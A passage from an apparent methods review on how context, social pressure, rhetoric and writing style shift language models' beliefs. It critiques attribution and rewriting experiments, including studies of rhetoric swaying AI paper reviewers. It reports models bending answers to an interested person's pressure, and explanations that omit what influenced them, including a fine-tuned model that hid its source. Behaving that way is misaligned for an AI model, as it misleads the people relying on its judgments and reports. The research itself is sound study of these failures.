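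- In reading, a model received up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political texts and summarised it. Seven were conservative, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven progressive, such as Marx's *Capital*.
- In research, a model looked up the same works on the web.

After reading or research, the models chose whether to support or oppose each of 51 policies, such as rent control and the death penalty. They also did small tasks that implied a stance. In one, the model acted as a border officer and decided whether to admit a traveller with missing documents. A second model then judged which policy the decision reflected.

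The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion column is for arguments from facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
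| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

During persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Research had less effect than reading, perhaps because the research agents worked from short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

The debate figures may be somewhat inflated. The researchers picked questions on which the two models had disagreed, and a model that gave an unusual answer by chance the first time might return to its usual one after any conversation. Having the models debate an unrelated topic would show how often this happens.

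Models that read a book usually moved towards its politics, and conservative books had more effect. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the models started out progressive and so had more room to move in a conservative direction. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, takes the consistent direction as a sign that the shifts are not noise. (It also describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the conservative texts, but they were only in its prompt.) This does count against noise, but it doesn't show whether a book's arguments or its tone caused the shift, since both would push the same way.

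The evidence for the conservative books is also firmer. After *The Conservative Mind*, Grok 4 switched sides on 47.1% of the policies, and its ratings on a separate 100-point scale moved an average of 54.7 points away from its initial position. After *Capital*, it switched sides on 27.5% of the policies, but its ratings showed no average movement away from that position (−0.1 points). Switching sides should move the ratings away from the initial position, so either these switches were small or the two questions measured different things.

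### Masking the relevant sentences

To find out what in the books caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues measured how similar each sentence was to each policy question, using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. For each question they selected the 10, 50, 100 or 200 most similar sentences. The model then read either the text with those sentences replaced by a redaction marker, or only those sentences. They did this for three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten questions.

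Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after the full conservative texts and 70.0% after the full progressive texts. The table shows the results for the two conditions.

| Sentences selected | Conservative, masked | Conservative, only these | Progressive, masked | Progressive, only these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
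| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 73.3 |

Masking had no consistent effect, and the researchers conclude that the shifts come mainly from framing that builds up over a whole text, not from specific relevant information.

The other condition, which used only the selected sentences, does not fit this conclusion. The paper says these sentences failed to produce the same degree of change as the full texts, but for Grok 4, 50 sentences produced exactly as much change (90.0% and 70.0%). So either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book was enough to cause the shift.

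*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) provides two measures that can express this. Sufficiency is how much of the full text's effect a set of passages produces alone, and necessity is how much of that effect disappears when those passages are removed. For Grok 4 and the conservative texts, the 50 sentences score 100% on sufficiency and about 7% on necessity, assuming that no answers would have changed without a text. Trinh and colleagues explain that this pattern arises when the remaining text can supply the same information.

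A political book could easily do that. An 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences at 20 words each, so masking 200 leaves 95% of the text. Similarity to the question is also a crude guide to relevance. Kirk wrote in the 1950s and doesn't discuss banning TikTok, but a general argument against state power is relevant to the question without resembling it. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures similarity of meaning more than "deeper forms of informational relevance". What they call broad framing may therefore include broad argument, and on the reasoning view a good argument can justify a change of mind.

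The test also used only three texts and ten questions, which gives 30 answers per cell, so the drop from 90.0% to 83.3% is two answers. DeepSeek V3.1, the other model in this test, changed only five (16.7%) and three (10.0%) of its answers after the full texts, so there were almost no changes for masking to remove.

Masking the same number of random sentences would show how much of the variation is due to chance. To separate argument from framing, the experimenters could give one group of models a dry summary of a book's arguments and another group a nonpolitical passage in the same author's voice. They would also need to control for the effect of the models' own words. The reading prompt included a request for a summary that would "fully capture the spirit of the document", so a model may have been swayed partly by its own sympathetic restatement.

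### Evidence crossed with pressure

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, crossed two parts of the input as in the drug example, but with pressure from an interested person in place of vivid style. They wrote 36 scenarios in 12 fields, from healthcare to finance. In one, the model judges whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. Each scenario has these parts:

| | Active version | Control |
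|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A culture grows a harmful bacterium, and the patient has developed signs of localised infection in the lung | The file contains a provisional decision to prescribe but no new finding |
| Pressure | The clinic director says antibiotics should be prescribed today, before a holiday closure | The director asks to receive the final decision once someone has recorded it |

The evidence and the pressure always favour the same conclusion, which is to accept the proposition in half of the scenarios and to reject it in the other half. The two effects, counted as positive when the answer moves towards that conclusion, are

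E = ½ × (effect of evidence without pressure + effect of evidence with pressure)

P = ½ × (effect of pressure without evidence + effect of pressure with evidence).

For probabilities, E and P are the same averages as in the drug example, so they add up to the total shift. The models also made a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) and recommended an action on a five-step scale. For these, the effect of a change ranges from −1 to 1 and is the chance that a reply after the change is closer to the favoured conclusion than a reply before it, minus the chance that it is further away. These effects do not add up along a route, so E and P are not exact shares of a total for choices and actions.

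The researchers first tested their method on simulated answers whose causes they knew:

judgment = starting point + α × evidence + γ × pressure + noise

answer = judgment + λ × pressure + noise.

γ measures how much pressure changes the judgment, and λ measures how much it changes only the answer. One simulated reasoner had γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, and the method recovered 0.797 and 0.094. Another had γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, and the method recovered 0.118 and 0.807. Both reasoners respond to pressure by 0.9 in total, so their answers alone would look the same. The method could distinguish them only because it also used the simulated judgment. Without the judgment, it could recover only the total. Experiments on real models supply just the answers, so they cannot show whether pressure changed a model's judgment or only its answer.

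The simulations also showed why the four versions must match. When the evidence differed slightly between the versions with and without pressure, the estimated effect of pressure included part of the effect of the evidence.

For two small models with reasoning switched off, the results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and type of answer | Evidence effect (E) | Pressure effect (P) |
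|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, probability in points | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Qwen3 8B, choice | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Qwen3 8B, action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability in points | 0.6 (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 (−13.8 to −3.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

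Qwen's choices responded more to evidence than to pressure, while its recommended actions did the opposite.

Llama's evidence effect averages 0.6 points because its responses cancel out. Evidence for a proposition tended to raise the probability Llama gave it, but evidence against it often did too. This seems to be partly because Llama doesn't reliably match its number to the proposition it was asked about. In a separate check on 12 of the scenarios, Llama was also the least consistent of three models when asked about a proposition and its negation.

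### A control that was not neutral

The choice of control can reverse the sign of a measured effect. In an earlier version of the pressure control, the director asked the panel to apply the case record consistently and record whichever decision the materials supported. This seems like a fair baseline because it favours neither conclusion. The table shows the pressure effect on Qwen with each control.

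| Type of answer | "Follow the materials" control | "Send me the decision" control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in points | −0.4 (−2.0 to 1.5) | 1.1 (−1.1 to 3.6) |
| Choice | −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.07) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) |
| Action | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05) | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.36) |

Qwen appears to resist pressure in its choices when compared with the earlier control, but to give in when compared with the later one. The reversal is clear only for choices, because elsewhere at least one interval includes zero. Guo and Cui attribute the difference to the earlier control, which encouraged the model to use the evidence. In the antibiotics case, even the file without new evidence contains a provisional decision to prescribe, so an instruction to follow the materials could move the model in the same direction as the pressure.

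The settings used to generate the model's answers mattered even more. In the run behind this second table, the evidence effect on Qwen's actions was about 0.56 with the later control. In the main experiment, which used the same scenarios and control but standard sampling settings for both models, it was −0.04. Anyone claiming that a model "follows evidence" therefore needs to specify the settings.

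The pressure may also have contained some evidence. Two automatic judges rated its evidential relevance at an average of 1.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, but a clinic director's opinion may be evidence, so a small positive P could be reasonable. Crossing two parts of a prompt measures the effect of each, but someone still has to decide which part counts as evidence.

Guo and Cui record the size of the movement under pressure separately from its direction. When they told models not to change their judgment merely because someone wanted them to, the pressure effect on probabilities in Gemma 3 12B fell by 9.0 points, but total movement under pressure rose by 6.7 points. The model had started to move away from what the person wanted. A score for direction alone would have counted this as an improvement.

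### Changing the order

The position of a passage in the prompt can also affect a belief. Suppose the credence of 0.70 in the drug example came from a prompt with the trial result at the end, and moving the result to the beginning gives 0.62. The 8-point difference is due to order, and the division into 0.265 and 0.135 holds only for the original arrangement. The Shapley calculation does not measure this effect, because its two "orders" are the orders in which the experimenter adds the parts to the calculation, and each part always stays in the same place in the text.

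An order test shuffles the parts and averages the results. Five passages can appear in 120 orders, but five rotations are enough to put each passage once in each position. The test assumes that shuffling doesn't change the content. This is reasonable for separate trial reports, but not for a story or an argument whose third step relies on its second. The test also treats every effect of order as irrelevant, although a writer who puts a result first may be signalling that the result is important.

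Reordering the input can change the attribution as well as the belief. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026) warn that rewording an instruction or reordering retrieved passages can change the scores that standard attribution methods give each passage, even when the model's output stays the same. Anyone attributing a shift to a particular passage should check that the attribution holds after the passages are shuffled.

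### Scoring every sentence

Crossing works when an experimenter already suspects two or three causes. For a long prompt with no obvious suspect, context attribution gives every sentence a score for its influence on the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in three steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and repeat this many times.
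2. Each time, compute the log odds that the model would still give its original answer.
3. Fit a formula that predicts these log odds by adding up one score for each remaining sentence, with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero.

Usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement, so the method needs few repetitions. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a text, the method ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

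The formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up in log odds. In the drug example the error would be small, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the assumption to fail when many sentences carry the same information. If ten sentences all report the trial result, and any one of them is enough to produce the full shift, then each sentence matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens once in 512 random deletions. Each sentence gets about 0.2% of the effect, and the ten together get 2%. The Shapley division would give each sentence 10%, while deleting one sentence at a time would give each nothing. A book that makes the same argument on every page is close to this case, so low scores for its sentences would not mean that the argument had no influence.

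Sengupta and colleagues avoid rewarding repetition by scoring a passage only for what it adds to the rest of the prompt. In theory, two exact copies of a passage would therefore both score zero. Zero is correct for the second copy, but it also leaves the report that changed the model's belief with no credit.

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

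Later methods need less computation but add assumptions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the results of many deletions to train a predictor that works from the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the network draws on each earlier token. The predictor can then score a new text without any deletions, provided that the attention patterns that mattered in the training examples also matter in the new text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of deleting each token with a guaranteed limit on the error, and the number of model runs does not have to grow with the length of the prompt. The guarantee requires the output to respond smoothly as tokens gradually fade out, and the paper reports results consistent with this for a model with one billion parameters.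 Because the method estimates single deletions, it would still assign no effect to repeated information, however accurate the estimates.

Conversations add a problem, because one message can affect the answer through another. If a user's remark leads the model to write a sympathetic reply, and that reply shapes its final answer, deleting only the user's remark leaves most of its influence in place. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence backwards one step at a time, from the answer to the replies behind it and from those replies to their sources. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of true sources found by ContextCite's scoring from 41.6% to 85.7%.

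Trinh and colleagues criticise attribution methods because a sentence that supports the answer can get a low score if the model already had that information. This is a defect for verifying an answer, but in a study of belief change the low score is correct, because the sentence did not change what the model already believed.

The more serious limit is that attribution scores a whole sentence, without separating its content from its style. If "My sister was dying, and eight weeks later she was dancing" gets the highest score in a prompt about the drug, the model could be responding to the recovery or to how it is described. To find out which, the experimenter has to cross content with style, testing each version of the content in each style.

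### Asking the model what changed its mind

Asking the model why its credence shifted would be much less work than testing altered inputs, but the model could only guess. It has read the vivid trial report and not the plain one, so it hasn't observed what its credence would have been after the plain one. It would probably say the trial caused the shift, whether the style had contributed a third of it or none, because that is the most plausible explanation for believing in a drug after reading about a trial.

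A model's explanation that names only the evidence does little to show that style had no effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that models give this kind of explanation 98% of the time when style had no effect and 90% of the time when it did, and otherwise admit that the style was persuasive. The explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, for the hypothesis that style played a part, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's mind. An admission would be more informative, with a ratio of 0.10/0.02, or 5, but it would be rare.

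Guo and Cui make the same point about their own experiment, citing Turpin and colleagues' 2023 work on explanations that leave out what influenced the answer. A model can justify its answer by the evidence even when pressure helped to produce it, so they calculate their effects from the models' answers and ignore the reasons given. People's explanations can be incomplete too. In Honda and colleagues' study, none of the participants who chose the predicted wording mentioned the picture that had swayed them. Training can also make a model's explanations less complete, as when Sutradhar and Roger's fine-tuned model relied on facts in its prompt without naming the source.

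Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer is somewhat different, because the answer can depend on it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry apply their method to such reasoning to find which sentences influenced the answer. But this shows only that the answer followed from the reasoning. If the vivid style led the model to dwell on the drug's benefits, the reasoning would contain only remarks about benefits and would not mention the style.

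A model's explanation can still suggest what to test. An experimenter could ask the model to predict what its credence would have been without the vivid language, then remove that language in a new conversation and compare the prediction with the credence the model gives. If the predictions were accurate over many prompts, the model's explanations would deserve some trust for prompts of that kind.

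## Separating style from content by rewriting

To cross content with style, an experimenter needs each report in at least two styles. The second version is useful only if it makes the same claims and reports the same evidence as the first. Researchers now mostly have a language model write the second version, a method called content-preserving rewriting.

### How the method works

For the drug report, the procedure has five steps:

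1. List everything that must survive, such as the number of patients, the recovery rates on the drug and on placebo, the side effects and the authors' conclusion.
2. Have a rewriter produce a vivid version that keeps every item and adds none.
3. Check each item on the list against the new version, and look for additions.
4. Show each version to the model in a separate conversation and subtract one credence from the other.
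5. Repeat this with many reports and average the differences.

Each report is compared with a rewritten version of itself, so it serves as its own control. If an experimenter instead compared vivid reports on some drugs with plain reports on others, the difference in credence could come from the drugs rather than the style.

The third step is the hardest. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine learning papers in more and less confident language. They then measured how similar the passages in each rewrite were to those in the original, where 1 means identical. The less confident versions scored 0.998, although they contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. A similarity score can evidently miss a change in how confidently claims are stated, which is the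 change that matters most here. A separate measure of factual consistency was more sensitive, at 0.895 for the less confident versions and 0.965 for the more confident ones.

Human checkers also have trouble judging whether a rewrite has kept a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers checked rewrites of 282 claims. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

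### Six kinds of rhetoric in AI peer review

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) applied the method to AI models that review scientific papers. The study used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper once in each direction along six dimensions of rhetoric, producing 2,880 manuscripts. Five models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites without being told which was which.

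The table shows the average change in a paper's overall rating, on a scale that goes up to 10.

| Dimension | Positive version / negative version | Positive | Negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More / less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | Bolder / more cautious claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope framing | Broader / narrower statement of where results apply | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
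| Contribution salience | Contributions signposted / woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | More formal / plainer expression | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | Harder / simpler words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

A rating of 6 or more counts as a weak acceptance. The share of such ratings differed between the positive and negative versions by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. Novelty and evidence framing affected soundness and contribution scores more than presentation scores, so the reviewers seem to have taken this rhetoric as a sign of scientific merit.

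This counts as an effect of style only to the extent that the rewriting preserved the content. The rewriters had instructions to preserve methods, settings, reported values and findings, and to broaden claims only as far as the evidence supported. But they could revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and individual sentences didn't have to keep their meaning. A program checked that citations, labels, figure files, equations and code were intact, but this check would not detect whether a claim had become stronger.

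The three dimensions with the largest gaps are also the closest to content. For example, a conclusion restricted to the two datasets a paper tested is arguably a narrower claim than an unrestricted one. Changes in vocabulary and sentence structure, which are the least likely to alter a claim, had almost no effect. The reviewers may therefore have responded to a change in tone alone, or to changes the rewriter made to the claims themselves.

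A stricter prompt did not solve the problem. It required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered the average rating by 1.36 points, but the gap for evidence framing was larger with the strict prompt (0.72) than with the standard one (0.46). Li and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity across reviewers.

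The difference in score between two opposite rewrites of a paper is more informative than the change from the original. Claude Sonnet 5, as a reviewer, rated rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals on average, so rewriting itself had an effect. Papers that a reviewer first scored low also tended to rise, and those it scored high tended to fall. Random error in the first score would produce this pattern, as it does in the Martingale Score, and most manuscripts received only one review from each model. Both problems largely cancel out in a comparison of two rewrites of the same original.

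The gap also depends on which model does the rewriting. For evidence framing, it was 0.41 with GPT-5.5 and 0.77 with Opus 4.8, although both had the same instructions. An experiment with one rewriter therefore measures the effect of that model's version of a style.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly found, in a larger set of papers, that the confidence of the language had a strong and consistent effect on AI reviewers, while features associated with native or non-native English had smaller effects that varied between models. They conclude that reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but much of the effect could be a penalty for unusually heavy hedging. The confident versions had only 0.7 fewer hedges per 1,000 words than the originals, while the unconfident versions had 12.1 more.

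### Earlier models and relevance

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an influential earlier study, found almost the opposite. Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, each with one web paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They measured how often a model's answer agreed with each paragraph, then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs and measured again. The models tested, all now obsolete, included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

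Adding scientific references or a more objective tone, which people tend to find credible, had a neutral or negative effect compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Making a paragraph look more relevant helped substantially, even when the only edit was an opening line stating that the text was about the question. That line contains no evidence about aspartame, so its effect is hard to justify on the Bayesian view.

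The result about style is less clear because several of the stylistic edits also changed the content. Adding references or further information adds claims, and a model is not wrong to ignore a reference that an editor invented.

Later studies have found larger effects of wording. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. For example, one claim appeared as both "London is the capital of France" and "The capital of France might be London". They used fixed templates, which avoids the unintended changes a rewriter can introduce. Across 16 open models, claims were more persuasive than average when they used formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals or the tone people use with children. They were less persuasive than average when they expressed weak certainty or were reported as someone else's belief.

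Du and colleagues think it is right for such differences to influence a model. That is reasonable when the difference is the word "might" or a named authority, but wording a claim about France as if for a child does not make it more likely to be true.

*Align Documents to Questions* (2026) gave models a correct document from a search and an incorrect one written by a language model. Llama 3 answered only 19.4% of the questions correctly, but 77.4% after a rewriter restyled the correct document. The paper attributes the difference to a bias towards the style of generated text. But the rewriter also tailored each document to the question, so some of the gain may come from the preference for relevance that Wan and colleagues described.

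In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, a direct successor to their study, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers, and used rewriting to add copies. Paraphrases of one document changed 70 to 77% of answers, while distinct documents changed 63 to 68%. When answers did change, though, it took fewer distinct documents (about 1.4 on average) than paraphrases (2.0), so the models did not simply prefer repetition to new evidence.

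### What rewriters change without being asked

A model told to change one feature of a text often changes others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and model revisions of essays about self-driving cars. Human editing usually changed the frequency of each type of emotional word by less than 5%. Language models changed these frequencies more, and in one example the model removed the essay's mention of the cars' drawbacks. If a rewriter left out the drug's side effects, the tested model's credence could rise because of the missing information rather than the change in style.

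Rewriting is especially likely to change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify scientific and medical sentences. Depending on the model, an average of 30% to 49% of rewrites expressed a different degree of certainty from the source, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one case, a radiology report suggested lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. For two models, the share of rewrites that changed certainty rose to about 75% when they rewrote scientific findings as news. Instructions in the prompt made these changes less common but did not eliminate them.

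These results matter for any comparison of genres. If a news version of the trial report is more persuasive than the original, the reason may be that the rewrite dropped a hedge such as "may".

Another problem is that some styles never occur with some contents. A writer can't present a trial with eight patients and no control group as a triumphant proof without hiding its size or overstating its conclusion. A rewriter asked for that version must either change the content or produce a text that readers wouldn't normally see. In the second case, the model may be reacting to the strangeness of the combination.

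### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of a rewriter's side effects. They rewrite each text into the opposite style, then rewrite the result back, and compare the two rewrites with each other. For a report *y* that is originally vivid, the estimated effect of vividness is

credence after Re(Re(*y*, plain), vivid) − credence after Re(*y*, plain),

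where Re(*y*, plain) is the rewriter's plain version of *y*. For an originally plain report, the vivid version comes first and the plain one second. They developed the method for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training, but the calculation works for credences too.

Suppose vivid prose raises a model's credence in the drug by 0.10, and the rewriter also corrects typing errors, which raises it by another 0.05.

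| | Original, with errors | First rewrite, corrected | Rewrite of the rewrite, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that began vivid | Vivid: 0.60 | Plain: 0.55 | Vivid: 0.65 |
| Report that began plain | Plain: 0.50 | Vivid: 0.65 | Plain: 0.55 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.05 for one report and 0.15 for the other. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.10 for both, because neither rewrite contains errors.

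Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating how much the reward depends on whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect it. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also corrected the errors and raised the reward to −5.6, where it stayed after the second rewrite. Using a single rewrite, they would have estimated that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while the double rewrite correctly gives zero. As they added more errors across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

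The proof that the method works needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the style. If the rewriter leaves out a drug's side effects only when it writes vividly, for example, part of the effect of that omission can still show up as an effect of vividness.

Side effects can also build up with each rewrite. In the medical paraphrases that Belem and colleagues studied, Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of examples after one rewrite and 40% after five. Suppose each rewrite in the drug example adds 0.02 to the credence by strengthening the wording. The double-rewrite estimate is then 0.12 for reports that began vivid, because their vivid version was rewritten twice, and 0.08 for those that began plain. These errors cancel only if the collection contains equal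 numbers of each. Rewriting every original once in each direction, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this, but it still works only if the side effects are the same in both directions.

### Estimating what the comparison left out

The typing errors are an example of omitted-variable bias, which arises when an analysis leaves out something that affects the outcome and is associated with the feature under study. The risk is greater when researchers compare existing texts instead of rewriting them, because existing vivid and plain reports differ in many ways besides vividness.

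A general theory by Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, shows how to limit the size of the bias without knowing what was omitted. It only requires a judgment about how much the omitted variables could explain. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, adapted it to text. They separate the attribute of interest, such as vividness, from the rest of the language, which they represent as a list of numbers and adjust for. Any such list loses information, and the resulting bias satisfies

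|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

- σ is the typical error when predicting the reader's judgment from the attribute and the list.
- ν is the typical size of the weights that make vivid and plain texts comparable. It is large when some contents almost always appear in one style.
- C_Y and C_D express how much the omitted features could add to the prediction of the judgment and to the weights. The researcher has to choose them.

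Suppose the estimated effect of vividness on credence is 0.10, with σ = 0.2 and ν = 2, which is its value when every kind of content is equally likely to be vivid or plain. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.3, the bias is at most 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036, so the true effect lies between 0.064 and 0.136 (ignoring sampling error). If both are 0.5, the bias could be as large as 0.10, so the true effect could be zero.

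The possible bias grows when a style seldom occurs with some contents. Suppose now that half of the reports are on topics where only 5% of texts are vivid. The rare vivid texts then get a weight of 20, and ν rises to about 3.5. With C_Y and C_D at 0.5, the possible bias grows to about 0.18, so we can no longer tell even the direction of the effect from the data.

A more detailed list of numbers reduces σ but can make ν worse. If the list captures nearly everything about a text, it almost determines whether the text is vivid, so there are few comparable texts in the other style. Lin and colleagues call this the fidelity-overlap tradeoff.

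The bound is only as good as the chosen values of C_Y and C_D, which cannot be determined from the data. A later paper by the same researchers, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), sets a plausible range by benchmarking against observed data. This is sensible as long as the omitted features aren't much stronger than the measured ones. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that they are for vivid reports, since a general measure of meaning might miss a single hedging word such as "may".

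### Is a hedge style or content?

Everything so far assumes that style and content can be separated. Confidence markers, such as hedges ("may") and boosters ("clearly"), are the hardest case for this assumption.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat expressions of confidence as style. They distinguish the confidence a text expresses from the strength of its claim, and they instruct the rewriter to change only the wording, not the scope, evidence or meaning. There is a good case for this when the text includes the evidence, because a reader who has the full trial results can judge how strongly they support a drug whether the author writes "the results suggest" or "the results show". Writers also hedge out of habit or convention, and native and non-native speakers of English differ in how they hedge.

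Other researchers treat the markers as content. The rules in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) require rewrites to keep every hedge and intensifier unchanged and forbid presenting an aim as an achievement. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether an AI judge notices a real change by using rewrites that claim more than the evidence supports but keep the facts, register and length the same. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) summarises the work of the linguist Ken Hyland, who described hedging as a way to express precision as well as caution. "The drug may work" is a different claim from "the drug works", since a person can accept the first and reject the second.

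An example from Macharla Vasu and colleagues' paper shows how easily a change of tone can change a claim. They had a passage from their introduction rewritten. The original said that their framework preserves a paper's content, but the low-confidence version said that it perturbs a paper "while seeking to preserve" that content. A careful reviewer should treat the two versions differently, because the original reports an achievement and the rewrite only an aim.

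Whether a hedge carries information depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose an author with a credence of 0.60 writes that the drug may work, and a rewriter changes this to a statement that conveys 0.95. A reader who trusts the author completely and has no other evidence moves to 0.60 or 0.95, so the hedge is nearly all the content. A reader who has the trial results, and knows that the author had nothing else to go on, should be at 0.63 with either wording. Most scientific papers fall between these cases because their authors know about failed attempts and odd results that they did not report, so a hedge can carry information even when the data are in the text.

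An experimenter can separate style from content only relative to the list drawn up in the first step. If the list contains just the methods and results, the rewriter can change hedges, and the experiment measures how much a model relies on the author's stated confidence. Some of that reliance may be justified. If the list also includes the author's confidence in each claim, the rewriter can replace "may" with "might" but not with "will", and any remaining effect is much easier to call drift. Running both versions of the experiment on the same papers would show how much of the AI reviewers' response to rhetoric was due to stated confidence.
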